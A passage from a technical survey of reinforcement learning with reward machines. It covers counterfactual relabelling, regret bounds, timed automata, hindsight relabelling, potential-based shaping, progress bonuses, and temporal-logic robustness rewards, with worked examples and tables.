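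### Later comparisons

Krug and Neider found that QRM reached the best possible performance in their discrete tasks, while a deep Q-network did worse even though it received the last 100 states, which covered every step the tasks needed. The deep Q-network did not receive the automaton state, so this test does not show how much of QRM's advantage came from relabelling.

Corazza and colleagues isolated the effect of relabelling by giving both agents the same automaton. In their genetic therapy task, the agent moves around a grid, and a patient's symptoms get worse until the agent has visited three gene sites in the right order, returning to the first before going to the last. The symptoms then start to improve. In their traffic task, the agent controls the lights on a road with three intersections and must avoid a pattern of signals that attracts more cars. They trained each agent for 500,000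 steps with 50 random seeds.

| | Genetic therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton states updated per step, first 100,000 steps | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Average gain in return from relabelling, first 100,000 steps | 3.4 | 16.2 |
| Final return without relabelling | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| Final return with relabelling | 86.1 | 66.6 |

Relabelling helped less in genetic therapy partly because the agent soon learned to trigger the recovery. After that, only one automaton state had the right dynamics, so there was nothing to relabel. Relabelling gave similar gains when the agent had to infer the automaton during training.

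In theory, both versions eventually reach the same policy, but the genetic therapy agents trained without relabelling had almost stopped improving by the end of training, and their return was still lower. Only 54% of their episodes had reached the recovery phase by the tenth step, compared with 90% for the agents trained with relabelling.

### How much reuse can save

Theoretical work on related algorithms measures the benefit by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, studied an algorithm that estimates the environment's transition probabilities from data pooled across all automaton states, since these probabilities are the same whichever state the automaton is in. It then combines the estimates with the known automaton.

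Let $O$ be the number of environment states, $A$ the number of actions, $Q$ the number of automaton states, $H$ the length of an episode and $T$ the total number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of the algorithm's regret is $\sqrt{HOAT}$. An algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary MDP cannot guarantee less than $\sqrt{HQOAT}$. The GeoGrid task of visiting six objects in any order needs 64 automaton states, so pooling reduces the main term by a factor of $\sqrt{64} = 8$.

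However, the other terms in Lin and Zhang's bound are large, so the main term dominates only when $T \geq H^3O^3A^2$. For the office, with 108 cells, four actions and 100-step episodes, that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps. The result explains why automaton states need not slow learning, but we cannot use it to predict the gain in a realistic training run.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that must also learn the automaton's transition probabilities. Its regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt{Q^2E + O^2A}$ instead of $QO\sqrt{A}$, where $E$ is the largest number of labels that matter in any automaton state. The new bound adds terms for the sizes of the automaton and the environment rather than multiplying them. With $Q = 10$ and $E = 4$ in the office, it is about ten times smaller.

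### Computing cost

CRM needs fewer steps in the environment but more computation for each step. The table gives the average training times that Toro Icarte and colleagues measured without shaping.

| Environment | Tasks | Ordinary learning | CRM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | One | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 4.8 |
| Office | Four | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 11 |
| Minecraft-like | One | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 7 |
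| Minecraft-like | Ten | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 38 |
| Water world | One | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.1 |
| Water world | Ten | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 7.5 |

The amount of computation grows with the number of tasks because the agent relabels each step for every automaton state of every task. In water world with one task, this added little time because a graphics processor handled the larger batches in parallel. The extra computation is easiest to justify on a real robot, where each step takes time and causes wear. In a fast simulator, running more steps may be faster than relabeling.

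### Where relabelling does not help

CRM needs an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning. For example, a trained office robot moves down from cell (4, 6) when it has coffee. CRM relabels that step as if the robot had no coffee, but the robot's policy would rarely choose to move down in that case. On-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO therefore cannot use the relabelled step without some correction.

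CRM also does not send the agent anywhere new. It can give the agent the final reward early only if the agent can make the last step of the task before completing the other stages. In the earlier example with four subgoals, the agent could find each subgoal only after the one before it, and the first completion took 10,000 episodes on average. Suppose instead that all four places are open from the start and the agent, while exploring, reaches the last one in one episode out of ten. It would receive a relabelled reward after about 10 episodes, and updates from later steps could pass this value back through all the stages before the agent had ever completed the task.

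If the last place is behind a door that opens only after the third subgoal, the agent still needs 10,000 episodes to get its first relabelled reward. Until then, every copy of every step has a reward of zero, and an agent whose values start at zero learns nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues got unreliable results for this reason when a simulated running robot had to pass a series of points and was rewarded only at the farthest one.

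### Counters and clocks

Relabelling also works with more expressive automata. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to reward machines and proves convergence with the same argument as for CRM. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relabels steps in automata for tasks that never end.

Some tasks also have deadlines or minimum waiting times. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced timed reward machines, with clocks that measure elapsed time. For example, a transition can require that a taxi picks up its passenger when the clock reads at most 14. The agent chooses both an action and how long to wait before taking it, and the product MDP includes the clock values.

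Suppose the taxi picks up the passenger when the clock reads 16, which is too late. The agent can relabel this step as if the clock had read 13, and learn the value of an on-time pickup. It can also relabel the step with a different delay, because waiting affects the clocks but not the environment.

The number of possible copies grows quickly. If the largest number in any timing condition is 14, each clock has 16 relevant values (0 to 14 and "more than 14"), and there are 15 possible delays. Two clocks then give $16^2 \times 15 = 3{,}840$ combinations for each automaton state. Roy and colleagues therefore use only clock values close to the real ones, usually less than 5 units away, and delays that satisfy the condition of some transition. In their experiments, they kept the 15 copies with the highest rewards.

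This last choice could bias the estimates if the reward depended on a random outcome, because the agent would learn from lucky outcomes more often than unlucky ones. Corazza and colleagues avoid this by choosing which automaton states to update before the agent sees the outcome.

Roy and colleagues ran their tests in two standard environments, Taxi and Frozen Lake (a slippery grid with holes). They changed only the clock values and delays, not the automaton state, so that they could measure the effect of those changes. Over 10 runs of up to 300,000 steps, this relabelling produced clearly higher returns and shorter episodes.

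Roy and colleagues also allowed delays that were not whole numbers, in which case an optimal policy may not exist. If the agent must wait for more than zero time but every moment of waiting reduces its reward, there is always a shorter delay that is better. They approximated such delays with clock values just above or below whole numbers, and proved that the resulting policy can be as close to optimal as desired if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Their largest product had over 23 million states, but the agent visited only 2,990 of them during training.

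Clocks don't make the reward less sparse. In another Taxi task with three timing conditions, an agent rewarded only for completing the whole task did not learn reliably, while one with intermediate rewards did.

### Changing the goal as well as the stage

CRM does not help when the agent never reaches the final goal. Hindsight experience replay (HER) addresses this by changing the goal. If a car tries to reach one parking space and stops in another, HER relabels the run as a successful attempt to reach the second space. A network trained on many such goals can generalise to the intended one. However, an automaton can express tasks that HER alone cannot, such as reaching a place while avoiding certain objects.

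Olivieri and colleagues combined the two methods for tasks whose events are conditions on numbers, such as

$$(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < 0.03^2$$

for being within 0.03 of the point $(a, b)$. A general-purpose solver checks these conditions, so nobody has to write a labelling function for each task. The constants $a$ and $b$ also give HER a goal that it can change.

After each run, the agent copies the trajectory once for each automaton state and relabels each copy as in CRM. It then applies HER to each copy, using the last state of the trajectory as the new goal. With $|Q|$ automaton states, the agent generates $2|Q|$ artificial trajectories per run, or eight if there are four states.

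Olivieri and colleagues tested four tasks in a simulated car park, with 20 runs per method. All the methods used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions:

- When the car had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a point, CRM alone did about as well as the best method.
- When it had to pass one checkpoint and then park in a particular space at the correct angle, CRM fell behind the methods that used HER.
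- When it had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park, only the combination learned a successful policy.

This pattern fits what each method changes, since CRM helps with additional stages and HER helps with a final goal that is hard to find. In a second environment, a two-joint robot arm, the differences were smaller and no method was best on every task, although combining CRM and HER led to faster learning on two of the three tasks.

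## Paying for progress through the automaton

Relabelling gives an agent nothing to learn from if every relabelled reward is also zero. The designer can instead reward the agent for reaching subgoals by giving it a positive reward whenever the automaton advances. This works with any learning algorithm, including on-policy methods such as PPO, but carelessly chosen rewards can teach the agent the wrong task.

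In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example. An agent loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right followed by a move left now earns $3 - 2 = 1$. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

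In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them.

### Payments that cancel out

The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Potential-based shaping then adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

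In Klassen's example, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each position to the right. A move right still adds 3 to the reward, but a move left now subtracts 3. Going back and forth therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any extra rewards.

The same cancellation happens in any sequence of steps. Over two steps, the added rewards come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

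The potential of $s_1$ drops out because the agent gains it on entering the state and loses it on leaving. Over $N$ steps, every potential except the first and last drops out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If terminal states have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true of an endless task if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero. For every policy $\pi$, the expected return with shaping is therefore

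$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and the gap between its return and any other policy's return does not change. Shaping also lowers the value of every action in a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

In a product MDP, the potential can depend on the automaton state. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for this kind of potential, but not for reward machines in general. A designer can assign any reward to a reward machine's transitions, including one that makes the agent go in circles.

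### Choosing the potentials

One simple potential is the number of automaton states minus the distance to success. For the coffee task, this gives 2 for $u_0$ (no coffee) and 3 for $u_1$ (has coffee). Both terminal states have potential zero.

Ng and colleagues used a similar idea in a grid where an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, with a penalty of 1 per step. As Klassen describes it, their potential after $n$ subgoals was

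$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $t$ estimates the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The formula assumes that the five subgoals are equally far apart and that the agent is halfway to the next one. With $t = 20$ and no discounting, each flag earns 4, which refunds the cost of the four steps it takes to get there.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials from the reward machine itself. They treat it as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any label $\sigma$ at each step. The value of an automaton state is then

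$$v(u) = \max_{\sigma} \big[ \delta_r(u, \sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u, \sigma)) \big]$$

with $v = 0$ for terminal states. Value iteration, which applies this equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, finds the solution. In the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the best label in $u_1$ is the office, so $v(u_1) = 1$. The best label in $u_0$ is the coffee machine, so $v(u_0) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

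Toro Icarte and colleagues use $\Phi = -v$ as the potential. The opposite sign, $\Phi = +v$, satisfies the same theorem. The table lists the reward each potential adds to a step, on top of the reward of 1 for a delivery.

| Step | $\Phi = -v$ | $\Phi = +v$ | Distance potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move without coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.2 |
| Fetching the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 | −2 |
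| Ordinary move with coffee | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | −1 | −3 |

With $\Phi = -v$, the agent earns almost as much for breaking a decoration as for a delivery without shaping. With $\Phi = +v$, a delivery earns a total of zero. Yet both potentials have the same best policy, as the returns from cell (4, 6) confirm:

| Behaviour | No shaping | $\Phi = -v$ | $\Phi = +v$ |
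|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move delivery | 0.73 | 1.63 | −0.17 |
| Breaking a decoration | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wandering forever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues say that $-v$ encourages the agent to fetch coffee, because ordinary moves afterward earn 0.1 instead of 0.09. But the agent gives up 0.09 on the step that fetches the coffee. The extra 0.01 on every later step is worth $0.01 \times 0.9 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.09$, which only offsets this loss.

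When the automaton state is uncertain, Parac, Nodari and colleagues average the potential over the possible states, weighted by the agent's belief in each. If a noisy detector makes the agent 65% sure that it has coffee, the distance potential is $0.35 \times 2 + 0.65 \times 3 = 2.65$, and the agent receives 0.39 for the step instead of the 0.7 it would receive if it were certain.

### What the agent learns first

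The potentials lead to the same best policy, but they affect early learning very differently. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\Phi = -v$, breaking a decoration for the first time raises the value of that move to 0.45, while the value of an ordinary move rises to only about 0.05. An agent that follows its estimates will therefore break decorations. Repeated updates eventually raise the value of wandering to 0.9 as well, but the agent has no reason to prefer wandering until it has learned about deliveries.

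With $\Phi = +v$, breaking a decoration lowers that move's value to −0.45. Ordinary moves also become slightly negative, so the agent prefers moves it has not tried. The penalty of 1 per move that Koenig and Simmons studied has the same effect on exploration, but it makes breaking a decoration better than a long delivery. Here the agent loses 0.9 if it breaks a decoration straight away, as much as it would lose by wandering forever.

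The distance potential gives the agent a reward of 0.7 for fetching coffee, and Q-learning can propagate this value to earlier moves before the first delivery. However, the reward for the first delivery is $1 - 3 = -2$, which lowers the estimated value of that move to −1. The agent then avoids the office until its estimates for other moves fall even lower. Dividing the potential by 3 would fix this, because the reward for a delivery would then be zero.

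Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains these differences. Suppose one Q-learning agent receives shaping rewards, and a second receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its Q-values. If both experience the same step, they make the same correction:

$$\alpha \left[ r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \right]$$

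where $q$ stands for the first agent's values. The two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Both agents choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values, as in greedy and $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

Shaping with $-v$ is thus equivalent to starting the Q-values at −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it. Trying almost any move raises its value, so the agent tends to repeat what it has already done. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal exponential, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. Shaping with $+v$ is always optimistic, because $v$ is computed as if the agent could trigger any event in one step, which makes it at least as high as the best return the agent can achieve.

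This may explain why Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping helped Q-learning on grids but not in continuous environments. Their Q-values on the grids started at 2, so shaping the coffee task with $-v$ was equivalent to starting them at 1.1 and 1. These values were still optimistic but closer to the true values, so the agent needed less experience to correct them. A neural network's outputs usually start near zero, so shaping with $-v$ makes them pessimistic. Shaping with $+v$ would be a simple way to check this explanation, but Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test it.

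For an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values directly and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping is more useful with a neural network, whose initial values are harder to set.

### A test with safety costs

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two potentials for shaping the cost of violating a safety rule in a 15 by 15 gridworld. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it reaches the automaton's accepting state, which marks a violation. One potential comes from value iteration on the automaton, and the other, a cycle-based potential, measures the distance back to the automaton's initial state.

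They tested both with two algorithms. RECREG trains a backup policy to avoid violations and lets it take over when the main policy proposes a risky action. The other is Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations.

| Algorithm | Value-iteration potential | Cycle-based potential |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG | Slightly unstable learning and a suboptimal result | More stable learning and an optimal result |
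| Q-learning with a penalty | A very safe policy that earned no reward | Better safety and better task performance |

Both potentials use the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so the form alone does not guarantee good learning. The results may differ because the value-iteration potential is nonzero in the initial automaton state, which changes the reward for every ordinary step there, while the cycle-based potential is zero in that state. The cycle-based potential is also infinite for a violation, which breaks the condition on terminal states and may have acted as an extra penalty.

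The comparison covers only one environment and one safety rule. It is also unclear which rule Goodall and Belardinelli used, because they give its automaton 22 states in one appendix and 4 in another.

### Why shaping cannot remove a trap

In the example with four forks, a reward of 2.5 for each fork passed stopped the agent from learning to leave at the first fork. These rewards were not potential-based, because an agent that passed two forks and then left could keep the 5 it had collected.

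A potential-based version would set $\Phi$ to 2.5 times the number of forks passed, and to zero once the episode ends. An agent that leaves after two forks then loses the 5 it had gained in shaping reward. The return $J(p)$ is the same as without shaping because the starting potential is zero. A different starting potential would raise or lower the whole curve without changing its slope. The agent still learns to leave, since shaping that adds a constant to every policy's return cannot remove a local optimum or make a plateau steeper.

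For a basic policy-gradient method, shaping changes the return from step $t$ onwards from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential acts as a baseline, like $b$, so it does not change the average gradient. GRPO gains even less if it scores each attempt by its total return. All eight attempts at a task start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to their scores. Subtracting the group's mean removes that constant, so the gradient is still zero if all eight attempts fail.

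Shaping can still help an agent that learns from value estimates. Suppose each of the four forks has nine exits and one mission branch, and a Q-learning agent can tell the forks apart. If every fork has a potential of 10, the agent behaves as if all its Q-values had started at 10. Taking an exit lowers its value, while the mission branch stays at 10 because it leads to another fork with untried branches. An agent that always takes the highest-valued branch will try each of the 36 exits at most once, so it completes the mission by its 37th episode. With random choices, the first completion takes 10,000 episodes on average.

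The local optimum in $J(p)$ still exists, but this agent does not follow the slope of $J(p)$. PPO is an intermediate case because it combines sampled rewards with value estimates. While those estimates are still poor, shaping can give PPO a signal as soon as the agent reaches a subgoal, instead of only at the end of the episode.

### Terminal states and time limits

A designer may want to give success a high potential and failure a low one. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this is unsafe. Suppose an agent can end an episode in one of two states, with these rewards and potentials:

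| Terminal state | Reward | Potential | Shaped value with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 |

The shaped agent prefers the first state even though the second is better. This happens because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the episode ends, and therefore on what the agent does. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step does not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials. Grześ solves it by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

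Shaping with $-v$ rewards the agent for breaking decorations because success and failure must both have a potential of zero, while the other states have negative potentials. Ending the episode therefore raises the potential, even when it ends in failure. If the designer wants failure to be worse than running out of time, the task's own reward has to include a penalty for failure.

Time limits cause the same problem, which is easy to overlook. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, episodes stop after 100 steps, and the coffee task uses the distance potential. A robot that fetches the coffee and then waits ends with a potential of 3, which contributes $0.99^{100} \times 3 \approx 1.10$ to the return. A four-move delivery contributes $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$. Both returns include $-2$ from the starting potential, so the best policy is now to hold the coffee until time runs out.

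Setting the potential to zero on the last step fixes this, because the waiting robot then loses everything it gained. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. If the time limit is only there to make training convenient, Q-learning can instead update as if the episode had continued, using both the potential and the estimated value of the next state.

### Bonuses that the agent keeps

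A progress bonus is a reward that the agent receives for reaching a subgoal and keeps afterwards. The bonus can change which policy is best. This is a risk, but it also allows the bonus to remove a trap, as the bonuses at the four forks did.

The most obvious risk is that the robot collects the same bonus repeatedly. If the automaton can return from "has coffee" to "no coffee", the robot could do this by putting the coffee down and picking it up again. The designer can subtract the bonus when the robot loses the coffee, or reward each transition only once per episode.

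Kwon and colleagues use a rule that prevents such loops. They define the difficulty of a transition as

$$h(q, q') = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible labels}}{\text{number of labels that trigger the transition}}$$

so a transition that half the labels trigger has a difficulty of 1. A state's distance to acceptance is the total difficulty of the easiest path to success. The agent earns a bonus equal to the reduction in distance, but only for transitions that the automaton cannot undo.

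Even without loops, these bonuses can create a trap. In one of their examples, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. Each of the first two flags earns a bonus of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Kwon and colleagues compare three policies:

| Policy | Progress bonus | Bonus with waiting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 |
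| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue flag after 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Yellow flag after 5 steps, which ends the episode | 0 | −0.69 |

The progress bonus makes it better to collect the nearer flag and never finish. With a reward only for completing the task, the second policy would have been better. The last column adds a penalty for every step on which the automaton does not advance, which makes failing quickly the best policy.

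### Adjusting the bonuses during training

Kwon and colleagues address this by raising the bonuses for stages the agent has not reached. After a fixed number of episodes, their algorithm checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is below a threshold, it finds the smallest distance to acceptance that the current policy reaches. It then adds a constant $\theta$ to the distance of every state at least that far from acceptance.

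In the example, suppose the agent has learned to collect only the blue flag. With $\theta = 100$, the distance after one flag rises from 1 to 101, and the distance at the start rises from 2 to 102. The first flag still earns 1, but the second now earns 101. The policy that collects both flags has a return of

$$0.9^{15} + 101 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 13.85$$

while the policy that collects only the blue flag still has 0.39. In the version with a waiting penalty, the algorithm also divides the penalty's weight by $\theta$. The successful policy then has a return of 12.97, and the other two have small negative returns.

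Kwon and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is large enough, a finite number of updates produces a reward for which some optimal policy gets as close to completion as possible. In the worst case, $\theta$ must exceed

$$\frac{\sigma}{p\,\gamma^{H-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the difference in return that the larger bonus has to overcome, $p$ is the probability of the successful path and $H$ is the length of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 100$ and $p = 1$, that is about 34,000 times $\sigma$.

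The theorem has two important limits. It describes the optimal policy for the adjusted reward, but the agent may not find that policy. It also measures a policy by the state closest to success that it can reach, however rarely, so a policy that completes the task once in 1,000 attempts counts as completing it.

The experiments covered the office, a taxi task, water world and a simulated running robot, with 10 trials per method. Each environment came in three versions: deterministic, with noisy actions, and with some subgoals impossible. The adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and better final policies than reward-machine methods with potential-based shaping. Adaptive rewards with a waiting penalty performed best overall.

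The largest advantage came when the task was impossible to complete, for example because the robot could not enter the office. The reward-machine methods learned little in these environments. An agent rewarded only for completion always gets zero there, and potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return. The evaluation, however, gave 1 point per subgoal, and the reward-machine methods did not train agents to maximise that score. The result therefore shows that progress bonuses are useful when partial completion has value, but does not show that they are better at teaching an agent to complete the task.

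Kwon and colleagues also gave the reward-machine methods a reward of 1 for each subgoal and kept the potential-based shaping. Performance fell in both the office and the taxi task. They suggest that the shaping may have caused the drop, because it can reward the agent for breaking a decoration. They used the published code for these methods, so the comparison may reflect the potential $-v$ more than potential-based shaping in general.

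On the running robot task, a simpler bonus of 1 for any transition that reduced the distance worked about as well as the adaptive rewards, because the subgoals were equally far apart and equal rewards suited them. The simpler bonus usually performed worst on the other tasks.

The adaptive method did worse than two of the reward-machine methods in the noisy office. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their agent settled on fetching coffee from the nearer coffee machine, which made the rest of the route longer. Both coffee machines trigger the same automaton transition and earn the same bonus, so the discounted bonus is larger for the nearer one.

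## Guidance between one subgoal and the next

Rewards that depend only on the automaton state do not help the agent find its next subgoal. In the office, the distance potential adds −0.2 to every ordinary move without coffee, whether the robot walks towards the coffee machine or away from it. Each stage is therefore its own sparse-reward problem, which gets harder as the subgoals get further apart. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, tested a potential of this kind on a 25 by 25 grid where an agent had to visit three corners in order. After 50,000 training epochs, neither this agent nor one rewarded only for finishing had learned anything useful.

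The automaton receives only "at the coffee machine" or "not at the coffee machine", but the labelling function often computes that label from a number, such as the distance to the machine. A designer can use the same number to reward the agent for getting closer.

### Turning a formula into a score

Quantitative semantics give a trajectory a number, called its robustness, in place of "true" or "false". A positive number means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative number means that it violates it. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness as a reward for robots with continuous states and actions. The score follows the structure of the formula:

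| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| $f(s) < c$ | $c - f(s)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | minus the score of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the lower of the two scores |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the higher of the two scores |
| always $\varphi$ | the lowest score of $\varphi$ at any step |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the highest score of $\varphi$ at any step |

For example, suppose a corridor is 10 m long, with the coffee machine at position 0 and the office at position 10. The robot is "at" a place when it is less than 1 m away, so the score for being there is 1 minus the distance. The task is to visit the coffee machine and then the office. Each step's value is the lower of the coffee score at that step and the best office score from that step onwards. The last column lists these values, and the robustness is the highest of them.

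| Position | Coffee score | Office score | Best office score from here on | Lower of coffee and best office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −7 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | −5 | −3 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 9.5 | −8.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −8.5 |

The result is −1 because the robot turned around 1 m too early. A reward of 0 for failure would have given it no information about how far short it fell.

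### What the score hides

If the robot had stopped at 8.5, outside the office, its robustness would also have been −1. The minimum depends only on the worst part of the task, so the robot gets no reward for progress on any other part. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They designed a different metric to counter it, and that metric sped up learning in their case study.

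Averaging the parts would reward all progress, but a robot with a coffee score of −0.5 and an office score of 1 would then average 0.25, a positive score even though it has no coffee. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) therefore treats soundness and "shadow-lifting" as separate properties. A metric is sound if its sign always shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, and shadow-lifting if partial progress raises it. The paper lists three metrics that are shadow-lifting and three that are not.

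Li and colleagues point out that the minimum also helps by concentrating learning on whatever currently limits success. But this works only if the scores have comparable scales. Their robot's gripper position ranged from 0 to 100, so they rescaled its scores by hand to keep the gripper from dominating the other parts of the task.

A second problem is that the robot gets a single score for the whole run, so the −1 above does not show that it was the second move that fell short. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which represents tasks as trees of subtasks, instead scores the trajectory so far after every step and rewards the agent for the change in score. In the corridor, these scores are −5, −5, −3 and −1, so without discounting the three moves earn 0, 2 and 2. The first move takes the robot towards the coffee machine but earns nothing, because the office is further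 away and determines the minimum. A first move to position 6, towards the office, would have earned 2.

The method adds reward terms for progress that the minimum does not reflect. It also needs a term for safety rules, because an "always" formula is scored by its worst step. Later steps cannot raise that score, so without the extra term the agent would have no reason to return to safety after a violation.

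Li and colleagues got good results even with one score per run. In their first task, a simulated three-joint arm had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles; in the second, it had to visit three goals in order. They compared robustness as a reward with a sparse reward and a hand-tuned distance-based reward. The hand-tuned reward did about as well as robustness on the first task but considerably worse on the second, where the sparse reward failed completely. However, they measured every policy by its robustness, which favours the agents trained on it.

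Their test on a real robot does not have this weakness. A Baxter robot learned to put bread in a toaster after 80 updates, each based on 10 runs of about six seconds. It then succeeded in all 10 trials, while a robot trained with a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open its gripper.

### Distances through the automaton

Balakrishnan and colleagues combine distances with the automaton, so that the robot's current stage determines which distance matters. They use a symbolic automaton, whose transitions have conditions on numbers, such as $x \geq 22$ and $y \geq 22$ for one corner of the grid. The estimated distance to completion from state $s$ and automaton state $u$ is

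$$D(s,u) = \min_{u'} \big[\, d(s, u \to u') + D_{\text{later}}(u, u') \,\big]$$

where $d$ is the distance from $s$ to the nearest point that triggers the transition, and $D_{\text{later}}$ adds up the distances between the remaining regions. The potential is $-D$, so the agent earns the reduction in distance at each step.

In the corridor, the coffee area runs from 0 to 1 and the office area from 9 to 10. Balakrishnan and colleagues define the distance between two areas as the greatest distance from any point in either area to the nearest point of the other, which is 9 here. At position 4 without coffee, the robot is 3 from the coffee area, so $D$ is $3 + 9 = 12$. Moving to 2 reduces $D$ to 10 and gives a reward of 2, while moving to 6 raises it to 14 and gives a reward of $-2$, so the robot now has a reason to fetch the coffee first.

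Agents with this potential learned the three-corner task relatively quickly. They also learned fastest on a 6 by 6 grid with one goal and a limit of 15 steps. On that grid, the potential based only on the automaton performed exactly as well as the sparse reward, because its value did not change until the agent reached the goal.

On a third grid, the agent could reach its destination through one intermediate region or through two. The automaton-only potential favoured the route with one, even though obstacles made that route much longer. The symbolic potential and the sparse reward both did far better than the automaton-only potential.

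Balakrishnan and colleagues rely on the potential-based shaping theorem to claim that the best policy stays the same. However, their formula does not reset the potential to zero when time runs out, so the best policy can change, as it did for the robot that held its coffee until the time limit.

The method needs the coordinates of each region and a way to measure distance. It does not use the positions of obstacles, so the estimated distance can be much too short.

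### Behind a wall

Suppose a subgoal is 2 m from the robot, directly behind a wall, and the only doorway is 6 m along the wall. After every 1 m step, the robot's reward is minus its straight-line distance to the subgoal. A robot that stands still gets −2 per step, or −200 in a 100-step episode. Going through the doorway takes 14 steps and gives a much better total of about −52.

But the robot's distance rises from 2 m to more than 6 m before it starts to fall. A robot that explores 3 m along the wall and comes back gets about 3.7 less reward than one that stands still for the same time. The added guidance therefore makes standing at the wall a local optimum. Using the distance as a potential would leave the best policy unchanged, but it would still attract the robot to the wall early in training.

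The length of the shortest walkable path avoids this problem because it starts at 14 m and falls by 1 m with every step towards the doorway.

In *Overcoming Exploration*, Cai, Aasi and colleagues (2022) find such a path with RRT\*, a planning algorithm that connects random points into a tree of obstacle-free routes and looks for shorter connections as the tree grows. They place a small ball around each point on the best route. The robot earns a reward when it enters a ball closer to the goal than any it has visited before, a much larger reward at the goal, and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. The planner does not account for how the robot moves, so the robot may be unable to follow the route exactly. However, it can skip balls and still earn rewards for later ones.

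Whether the robot is rewarded for reaching a ball depends on which balls it has already visited, so Cai and colleagues add the index of the furthest ball reached to the agent's state. This index works like an automaton state, so the route in effect replaces one distant subgoal with a chain of nearby ones.

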